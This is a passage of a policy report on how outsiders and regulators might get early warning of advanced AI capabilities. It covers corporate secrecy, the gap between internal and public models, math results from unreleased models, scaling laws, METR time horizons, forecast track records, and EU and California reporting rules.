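Papers that explain a method in full are the most useful, because outsiders can repeat the work and test whether the method improves with scale. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the model's size, training data and compute. It left all of these out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Other companies have become more secretive too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores leading developers on how much they disclose. Their average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though changes to the questions may explain some of the drop.

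Secrecy about training methods probably hinders outside observers more than competitors. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining how it had trained it. DeepSeek put a comparable model online 69 days later. It had already been working on similar methods, and it could run experiments to fill in what OpenAI had left out, which a regulator or journalist can't do.

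Patents give outsiders little warning. An application normally becomes public 18 months after filing, and by then the company may have used the method in several models. A company that prefers secrecy also doesn't have to file one.

A published test score shows that a model could do at least that well on the day of the test. A released product also shows a minimum level of capability, and its price and speed roughly indicate the model's size. But the developer chooses which scores to publish, so a missing score may mean that the model did badly or that the company has something to hide.

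Outsiders learn more when they set the problems themselves. For First Proof, a challenge in early 2026, leading mathematicians chose ten research-level problems from their own specialties. Some had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten. Experts could check the attempts without using the model, but only OpenAI knew exactly how the model had produced them.

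### When the papers stop

An outsider can also learn something when papers stop appearing. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. Two years later he searched foreign journals for new work on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, he found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published anything on the subject for two years. He wrote to Stalin that these countries must be working on a fission bomb and that the Soviet Union should start its own program.

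Flyorov was right about the reason for the silence, at least in Britain. The Register's *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (2007) quotes a November 1940 letter the physicist Patrick Blackett sent with four papers on uranium fission that "couldn't be published" because of the need for secrecy.

The first atomic test took place in July 1945, about five years after the silence began and about three years after Flyorov noticed it. He could infer from it that a project probably existed and what it was for, but not how close it was to success. He also suspected Germany, which never came near to building a bomb. Three years was not enough for the Soviet Union to catch up, and the Nuclear Museum dates the first Soviet test to August 29, 1949.

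Missing papers were a useful clue in fission research because few groups worked on it and they had recently been publishing eagerly. AI companies gradually stopped explaining their best methods for ordinary commercial reasons, so a missing paper is now normal. Thousands of other AI papers still appear, and a company with a secret could keep publishing about harmless subjects. A more sudden change might still be a clue, for example if all the leading companies stopped writing about one topic within a few months, but an observer would have to know the field well to notice it.

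### The gap between internal and public models

A company's best internal model is usually better than anything it sells. The difference can be expressed as a length of time:

gap = date the public can use a capability − date an internal model first had it

Outsiders sometimes hear about the capability partway through this period, from the company or a leak, but they still can't test the model themselves.

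| Model | The developer had it | Outsiders heard of it | Outsiders could use it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 | About 6 months |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | By February 24, 2026 | March 26, 2026 | April 7, 2026 (selected partners) | At least 6 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | By August 1, 2026 | August 1, 2026 | Early September 2026 | At least 5 weeks |
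| OpenAI's later mathematics model | By September 18, 2026 | September 2026 | Not by October 7, 2026 | At least 19 days |

Most of these figures are minimums, because a model may have had the capability for some time before the first known date. The AI Futures Project's guess of three to nine months is therefore compatible with all of them. Using models internally before release is also common. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adds Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to the models that companies appear to have used this way.

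Companies have sometimes disclosed a new AI capability months before they expected to release it. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad* reports that the company did not expect to release anything with that level of math ability for several months. Later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*, an OpenAI researcher said an improved version was still in development and would come out in the following months.

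As progress speeds up, a gap of the same length between unreleased and public models hides more. At the fifteenfold yearly growth in effective compute calculated earlier, a model six months ahead of the public one has about 4 times its effective compute. At twice that pace, which METR, an independent evaluator, estimated for Anthropic's models in November 2026, it would have 15 times as much. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* similarly argues that staff's two months of extra information would be worth far more during an intelligence explosion.

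The company itself may not know exactly what its internal model can do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that developers publish test results when they release a model or shortly afterwards, but outsiders don't know whether developers test internal systems as thoroughly. If they don't, they may discover a dangerous capability only when somebody uses it.

A gap between developing a model and releasing it can also be useful. Before any public release of Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, Anthropic gave selected partners access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) says that Mozilla reportedly fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser this way, about ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's previous model. In the paper's game-theoretic model of attackers and defenders, the best length for such a period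 is about 168 days. The partners could use the gap to prepare only because Anthropic had told them what the model could do.

### Mathematics from models nobody outside could use

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published mathematical results that showed outsiders how strong their unreleased models were. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. On August 1, it published ten more results, which OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes to an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model. Finding all ten would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charged for an existing model. Outsiders could use Astra about five weeks later, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

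By then OpenAI had another, better internal model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September this model produced a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model, on 372 problems. One manuscript has the date September 18 in its title, so at least some of the work was 18 days old when it was published.

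Outsiders could check many of these results without having the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026), and it repaired 14 others. A few mistakes among hundreds of results only slightly weaken the evidence that the model was very good at mathematics.

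The work was also cheap. Constantin reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and each result took about three hours of the computing used by OpenAI's most expensive public service. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly to $100 to $1,000 per result, or $37,000 to $372,000 for all 372. Satellites and chip counts would not have revealed work on that scale.

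It is harder to tell from such announcements how fast the models are improving, because success rates can't be compared unless the problems and the amount of computing are the same. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9% of them. After the August results, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, had passed on a rumor that OpenAI tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, or 2%. The newer rate is more than four times the rumored one from two months earlier, but the problems were different, the rumor is unconfirmed, and Leech and colleagues mention an earlier OpenAI announcement with a success rate of 45%.

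Later that month, Anthropic announced a result about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions, each involving up to three variables, can all be true at once. Computer scientists had widely assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. According to *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude research model found the core of a faster algorithm on October 16, without human input, after producing about 14 million tokens (fragments of words). By the conversion Leech and colleagues use, that much output would cost several hundred dollars in computing. Anthropic posted the paper on October 27, so outsiders learned of the algorithm 11 days after the model found it.

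OpenAI had announced its own refutation of the hypothesis a day earlier. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input that fits into a computer's memory. The discovery therefore gave nobody a practical way to solve large problems faster. It mattered to outside observers mainly because it showed that two companies had unreleased models capable of research at this level at about the same time.

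Mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of disclosure, because a proof is safe to publish and experts can check it without knowing where it came from. Neither is true of instructions for making a biological weapon. A company could show that its model had found flaws in software by publishing them, but it would have to wait until the owners had fixed them. Outsiders also can't safely assume that a model is as good at hacking or AI research as it is at proofs.

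Some mathematicians want AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models. Constantin reports that an advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study made this request in September, saying the practice could create a "two-tier system" in research. The group also asked companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the proofs. Publishing the rest would help outsiders judge the models, but ending the tests would remove one of the few ways outsiders can learn about a model before its release.

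### Three advances in hindsight

The table lists the main public signs that came before three advances that surprised many people. The last column counts time from the first sign that pointed to the particular system, because almost any advance builds on older papers.

| Advance | What was public beforehand | Who noticed | Release | Notice before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reasoning models | Paper on rewarding each correct step of reasoning (May 31, 2023); press reports of a project called Q* (November 22, 2023), later called Strawberry (July 12, 2024) | Journalists with sources inside OpenAI, then outside researchers | o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | Nearly 10 months |
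| DeepSeek-R1 | Paper with the training method it later used (February 5, 2024); public preview (November 20, 2024) | Specialists who tried the preview | January 20, 2025 | 2 months |
| Anthropic's Mythos | Draft announcement that Anthropic had left unprotected online (reported March 26, 2026) | Security researchers and Fortune | April 7, 2026, to selected partners | 12 days |

Lead time ends when the developer first has the capability, so it is shorter than the notice in the last column. Reuters wrote in November 2023 that Q* could already solve grade-school mathematics problems, so a weak version existed by then. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when it became as good as o1-preview, but that must have happened less than 10 months later.

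DeepSeek's preview gave almost no advance warning, because it already had much of R1's capability. Anyone with an account could have tried it two months before R1 came out, but most officials and investors either didn't or didn't see why it mattered. American technology shares fell only a week after the full release. DeepSeek also used too few chips for their number to have alerted anyone.

The public had no warning of Mythos before Anthropic began using it. Anthropic dates the model's first internal use to February 24, 2026, 30 days before the leak. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that staff used the model widely in the later stages of its development. Anthropic published detailed test results, including the jump in hacking ability, before it offered the model to the public.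 This was useful to people who had to defend their software, but it came too late for a government that might have wanted a say in whether Anthropic built the model.

None of the three cases gives useful warning if interpretation takes 6 months and action takes 9. An observer could get more warning only by starting from the research papers. OpenAI's paper on steps of reasoning came out more than 15 months before o1-preview, and DeepSeek's came out about 11 months before R1. But both were ordinary papers at the time, and an analyst would have had to pick them out from thousands of others.

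### Rumors that came to nothing

The signs of an advance seem clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. In March 2023 an entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that he had heard GPT-5 would finish training that December and that OpenAI expected it to reach AGI. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it was not AGI. Two other claims from 2023 also came to nothing. In September an anonymous account announced that AGI had been "achieved internally". Two months later, alongside the reports about Q*, someone posted a document on the message board 4chan claiming that OpenAI's system had broken a standard method of encryption.

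An observer in late 2023 therefore had several dramatic rumors about the same company, and only the one about Q* led to anything. Even that one was partly disputed. Reuters reported that researchers had warned OpenAI's board in a letter about a discovery that could threaten humanity, while The Verge cited a source who said the board never received such a letter. Unlike the other rumors, the Q* reports came from established news organizations with sources inside the company, and they described a specific, rather modest ability. Those features seem a reasonable test for future rumors, but it is easy to find a test that fits these rumors when their outcomes are already known.

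Companies raise false alarms themselves. In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that its model had solved ten open problems posed by Erdős. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) recounts that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of these problems, pointed out within days that the model had only found solutions already in print. In May 2026, Bloom was among the mathematicians who verified OpenAI's disproof of the 1946 conjecture, so anyone who had started ignoring such announcements after the false alarm would have missed a real result.

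Nobody has published a complete list of rumors recorded as they appeared, so the share that turned out to be true is unknown. An agency could start such a list now, recording a date and a probability for each rumor, and after a few years it would know how much weight to give new ones.

### Could a company keep an intelligence explosion secret?

The gap between developing a model and releasing it has so far been weeks or months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher writing for the AI Futures Project, argues that companies will have strong reasons to lengthen it once AI can do AI research. Their leaders may fear that disclosure would anger the public, push rivals to race harder, or lead a government to shut them down. They could use such an AI to build better ones while only a few internal teams knew what it could do. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the latest systems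 were safe.

Kokotajlo expects such a company to tell the White House. A president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who was already involved would be more likely to treat the whistleblower as a traitor. The White House could therefore know about the project while Congress, the regulators and the public did not.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that a system that automates scarce expertise may be worth more to a company's own research than to its customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set internal goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Because these goals are public, outsiders know what OpenAI is trying to do and roughly when it hopes to succeed, but they may not find out when it does.

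For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal, a fifth expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on things such as the company's culture. The sample is small, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part, so the shares could be quite different among researchers as a whole.

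The most common reason participants gave for not releasing a model was that it would also help competitors. The next was that computing power is scarce, and serving customers leaves less of it for research. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing could be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries.

People who think a secret intelligence explosion is possible have also listed reasons it might fail, including the need to raise money. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year", which is much easier with growing revenue and an impressive new product. A company could keep its best models secret and sell weaker ones, as one participant expected, but this works only while the weaker models can compete with what rivals release.

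The company would also have to offer users something close to its best model if learning from millions of their conversations turned out to be the best way to train a very capable system. Kokotajlo acknowledges this possibility but does not expect it to prevent secrecy if AGI arrives in the next few years.

Employees might leak information about the project, although the company could replace many of them with AI systems. Foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out about it too, which gives the company less reason to keep it secret, but the agencies might not tell anyone else. Data centers are hard to hide, but the company would have built most of them before the fast phase began, and satellite images could not show the change in their use.

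In principle, outsiders could subtract the computing power a company needs for its public products from its total capacity, and notice if a large amount was left over. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that no company published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model, so for now outsiders can't make this estimate accurately.

Companies' behavior in 2026 is evidence that they would not keep everything secret. OpenAI and Anthropic both published striking results from unreleased models within weeks, and Anthropic disclosed that its staff reported being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview. Some of Field and colleagues' participants had cited a culture of boasting as one reason capabilities would not stay hidden. But publicizing a new proof brings prestige and gives away little. A company that announced it had automated its own research would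 be giving away a far more valuable secret, and outsiders would have no way of knowing if it had chosen to stay quiet.

Kokotajlo wants companies to promise to keep a public list of their best internal results once their systems reach certain scores. He also proposes giving at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model that a company still uses internally. Charnock and colleagues more modestly propose that companies report scores on tests of AI research skill after every major internal update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. If an intelligence explosion took six months, such reports would reveal it about halfway through, provided the company ran the tests honestly.

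## Whether known inputs predict new capabilities

An observer who knew how much compute a project had and how its earlier models performed could predict the next model's average performance quite well, but not when that model would gain a particular dangerous ability. Knowing who worked on the project would mostly help the observer guess what it was trying to build.

### Scaling laws

Developers measure how badly a model predicts text during pre-training with a number called the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that really comes next. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls smoothly as a power of compute:

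L = (C₀ ÷ C)^α

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, C₀ is a constant and α is about 0.05. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of about 11%. Later versions of the formula add a minimum loss, because text is partly unpredictable.

Developers fit such a curve to small training runs and extend it to a large one. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the model's compute. An outsider would find this much harder, because the curve's constants depend on the training data and methods, and algorithmic progress keeps changing them. Outsiders often don't even know how much compute a run used. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) guessed that no company had yet done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had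 released a year earlier, but they could not rule one out.

A developer who can predict a model's loss exactly still doesn't know what the model will be able to do. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little of that text is about, say, exploiting flaws in software. If one token in 10,000 is about this, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 1, the average falls by only 0.0001. OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain coding problems. But on a test of whether models judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, and GPT-4 unexpectedly did very well.

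The formula also contains no dates. An observer who knew when a company's chips would arrive could estimate when its models would reach a certain loss, but much of a model's ability now comes from post-training and tools. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) looked back in August 2025 on an argument that larger runs and much more reinforcement learning (training with rewards) might bring very fast progress that year. Developers did scale up both, but he saw no very large jumps. The next spring, Mythos Preview brought a jump in hacking ability.

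### Whether abilities appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collects tasks on which small models score no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do well. For example, GPT-3 models got almost no arithmetic right until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities appear this way, tests of smaller models will give no sign of them.

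Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps mostly come from the way researchers score the tests. Many tests give no credit unless the whole answer is right. If a task has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance of full success = pⁿ

A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time completes the whole task 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 90%, 35%. The model's skill may therefore be improving steadily while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the improvement looked smooth.

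The dispute remains open. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks models perform no better than chance until their loss falls below a certain level, even when scoring gives partial credit. All-or-nothing scoring is also often appropriate for dangerous abilities, because a cyberattack with one broken step may not work at all.

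But an evaluator who tests the steps separately can see a model getting close. This matters because an attacker can try many times. If the model succeeds at each step 63% of the time, a ten-step attack works only about 1% of the time, but 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator who tried each attack only once might miss this ability. To track the steps, though, an evaluator has to guess in advance which ones the attack needs and have access to the developer's models.

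### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon combines results from many tasks into one number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates an agent's success rate to the human time. It can be written as:

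chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, k is how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human time, that the agent completes half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people, so one with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, estimates that the horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or grown sevenfold a year. The lower end of the confidence interval is 107 days. The old tasks gave an estimate of 165 days (interval 129 to 211), so changing the tasks was enough to make progress look considerably faster. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, predicted a return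 to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute and could no longer grow so fast.

The best models are now nearly too capable for the test to measure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that the test has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

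These errors make it hard to predict dates, such as when the horizon will reach a month of full-time work, or 167 hours. Starting from 12 hours and doubling every 131 days, it would take 16 months, until about the middle of 2027. Starting from 5.3 hours, it would take 21 months, and from 66 hours, only 6. Uncertainty about one model's score therefore moves the predicted date by more than a year.

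Nobody knows which horizon would be dangerous, either. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had used horizons to forecast when a company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. They concluded that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether the trend will keep speeding up.

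An average horizon is also a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed on another third. METR publishes a model's horizon only after the model is public, so outsiders can get warning from these figures about future models but not about the one a company is already using internally.

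### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecasters can combine all this evidence with their own judgment. Two studies have compared recent forecasts with what happened. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) covers 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

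| What was forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's horizon at 80% reliability (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
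| SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test (*AI 2027*) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |

Todd found that the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and he suggests that an event they expected in six months typically took six to 18. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. An OpenAI model appears to have solved one in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

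These misses are correlated. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many of his forecasts were too low because he assumed a trend halfway between the old one and the new one. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo first calculated that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. They were grading a scenario they had helped write, but they publish the individual predictions, so others can check. At 75% of the pace, a development that the scenario placed two years ahead would take two years and eight months. An eight-month error is good for a general forecast, but it is longer than the 6 months assumed earlier for interpreting a sign.

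### The revisions of November 2026

Forecasters also keep revising their forecasts. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 until January 2025, 2028 that February, and the end of 2029 by August. His forecasts then moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for the automation of coding, an earlier milestone than AGI, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

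The biggest change came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that the use of AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. All of them now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

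Their methods still give quite different dates. If the trend in how much staff say AI helps them continues, such a system would arrive in mid-2028, while one version of their main model gives a median date of February 2027. The researchers also could not explain why the model had been so wrong in August.

Other recent forecasts are about different events, so their dates can't simply be compared.

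| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | The same | Under 50% in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 (previously 2031) |
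| Experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute | April and May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
| Superforecasters in the same poll | April and May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |

The revision by Sentinel, a forecasting group, comes from Croxton’s *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026). The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute’s *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked respondents when the milestone would arrive, assuming it arrives this century. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, thinks some people are overreacting to METR’s report, but he would be surprised if nothing close to an automated researcher existed by the end of 2028.

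Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 exists because the two forecasts are about different events. An AI could take over AI research, where experiments run on computers, long before it could do every office job. The institute also polled its panel half a year before METR's report. But these differences don't explain the whole gap. The AI Futures Project sees a substantial chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and that is at least about as hard as the institute's milestone. So the two groups still disagree by about two decades.

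The panel's record is a reason to expect the milestone earlier than its median forecasts. The same institute runs the panel whose forecasts Todd scored, and those forecasts mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. However, the misses were on tests and revenue over a year or two, so they are only indirect evidence about the automation of whole occupations.

Forecasts can depend as much on how a question is worded as on any evidence. In a survey of AI researchers at two 2015 conferences, the median forecast for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 44 years away. Researchers asked instead about automating every occupation said 121 years. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* noted that the second group had first given dates for several individual occupations, and may have felt they had to give a later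 date for automating all of them.

### Will there ever be an agreed alarm?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues in that 2017 essay that no event before AGI will make everyone agree that it is near. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where people were filling out forms. People who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but in five of eight groups of three, nobody did. Yudkowsky thinks that people worry about looking foolish, and that a fire alarm helps mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

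He then gives examples of experts who failed to predict an advance. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. People outside the leading project know even less than such experts, because progress depends on the best knowledge in the field rather than the average.

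Three months before Fermi achieved a nuclear chain reaction, he knew how to do it, but it still seemed far away to almost everyone else. Yudkowsky concludes that people can rarely predict the timing of such advances with confidence more than a year or two ahead. He also thinks any sign that one is coming will remain open to argument. For example, when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that chess was easier to automate than they had thought.

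One commenter compared waiting for AGI to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start, and it is still 20 rolls just before the 1 comes up. If AGI depends on a single lucky insight, watching for it will not help. AI has so far been more predictable than that, since measures such as time horizons have grown fairly steadily. Yudkowsky's examples are all cases in which experts were surprised, so they show that experts can miss an advance a few years away, but not how often this happens.

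Grace (2021), a researcher who has run several surveys of AI experts, disagrees about how people come to act on dangers. People often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was also ringing. She expects concern about AI to grow as evidence accumulates, people discuss it, and a few of them risk embarrassment by speaking up early, but she admits that this may not be fast enough. A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, a copy of her essay on the forum LessWrong, replied that if alarms are rare, their rarity is the problem, because nobody has built a way to make a danger obvious to everyone at once.

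Events since then support parts of both arguments. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* suggests that a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad could have been an alarm if experts had agreed beforehand that AGI would soon follow. They had not, and when OpenAI's model reached that level in July 2025, most people carried on as before. But METR's report on Anthropic changed several forecasters' minds within days, much as Grace would expect. It was not an alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, because other readers disagreed about what it meant.

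### General and specific warning

A general warning is evidence that somebody will probably build very powerful AI within some number of years. Outsiders already have this from published trends and forecasts, though they disagree about how many years. A specific warning would be evidence that a particular project will gain a particular ability in a particular month. Outsiders can't get this from the project's compute, staff and past results alone. They would need tests of the model itself or information from people who work on it, and even those people may have only a few months' notice, as Fermi did.

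A government can't restrict a particular project on the basis of a general warning, but it can use the time to prepare. In the earlier example, if an observer first noticed a project when its training run began, the response came 9 months too late. If the government had already obtained its legal powers and arranged access for inspectors, and could act within 1 month instead of 9, the response would be only 1 month late. Inspectors might make up that month if they could test early versions of the model, because they would not need half a year to work out what the sign meant.

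## What reporting laws and inside access give regulators

Some governments already have a few of these powers. The European Union and California require developers to report on their most capable models, and several companies let outside evaluators examine models or internal records. A government usually learns from a required report that a model exists, or soon will, and roughly how large it is. Someone with inside access can also see how fast the project is advancing.

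### When developers have to notify a government

The EU's AI Act requires the earliest notice of any law now in force in Europe or the United States. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. According to the Act's recitals, developers can know before training ends that a model will reach the threshold, because they allocate computing power in advance.

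Even a developer that waited until it had passed the threshold would have to give notice early in a frontier run. The run described earlier, with 100,000 H100s working for 90 days, would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in less than two days. Two weeks after that, about 74 days would remain.

The notice contains little information. The developer has to show that the model meets the threshold, and may argue that it still isn't especially risky. The model is still in training, so nobody can yet describe what it can do. The notice also doesn't show which project is most worrying, since the largest runs have probably already used more than ten times the threshold. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice send the Commission a much fuller report on a model's risks, but only around the time of release.

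The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a company that trained a model purely for its own use could argue that it has no obligations to the Commission. Lawyers disagree about whether that argument would succeed.

California's SB 53 covers internal use, but it does not require notice before training. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A company could therefore use a new model for three months before the state learned of its risks. The summaries are exempt from California's public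 records law, so the public may never see them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its final version follows California's law closely, but developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

The United States briefly had a federal rule that required more. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. These companies had to describe their plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power if it reached 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s at their rated 8-bit speed. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent version with quarterly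 reports, covering anything a company planned to do within the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the proposal.

| Law | Before training | Internal use | Release | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Yes, if the developer knows the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | No separate notice, and coverage is disputed | Risk report from companies that signed the code | Without undue delay |
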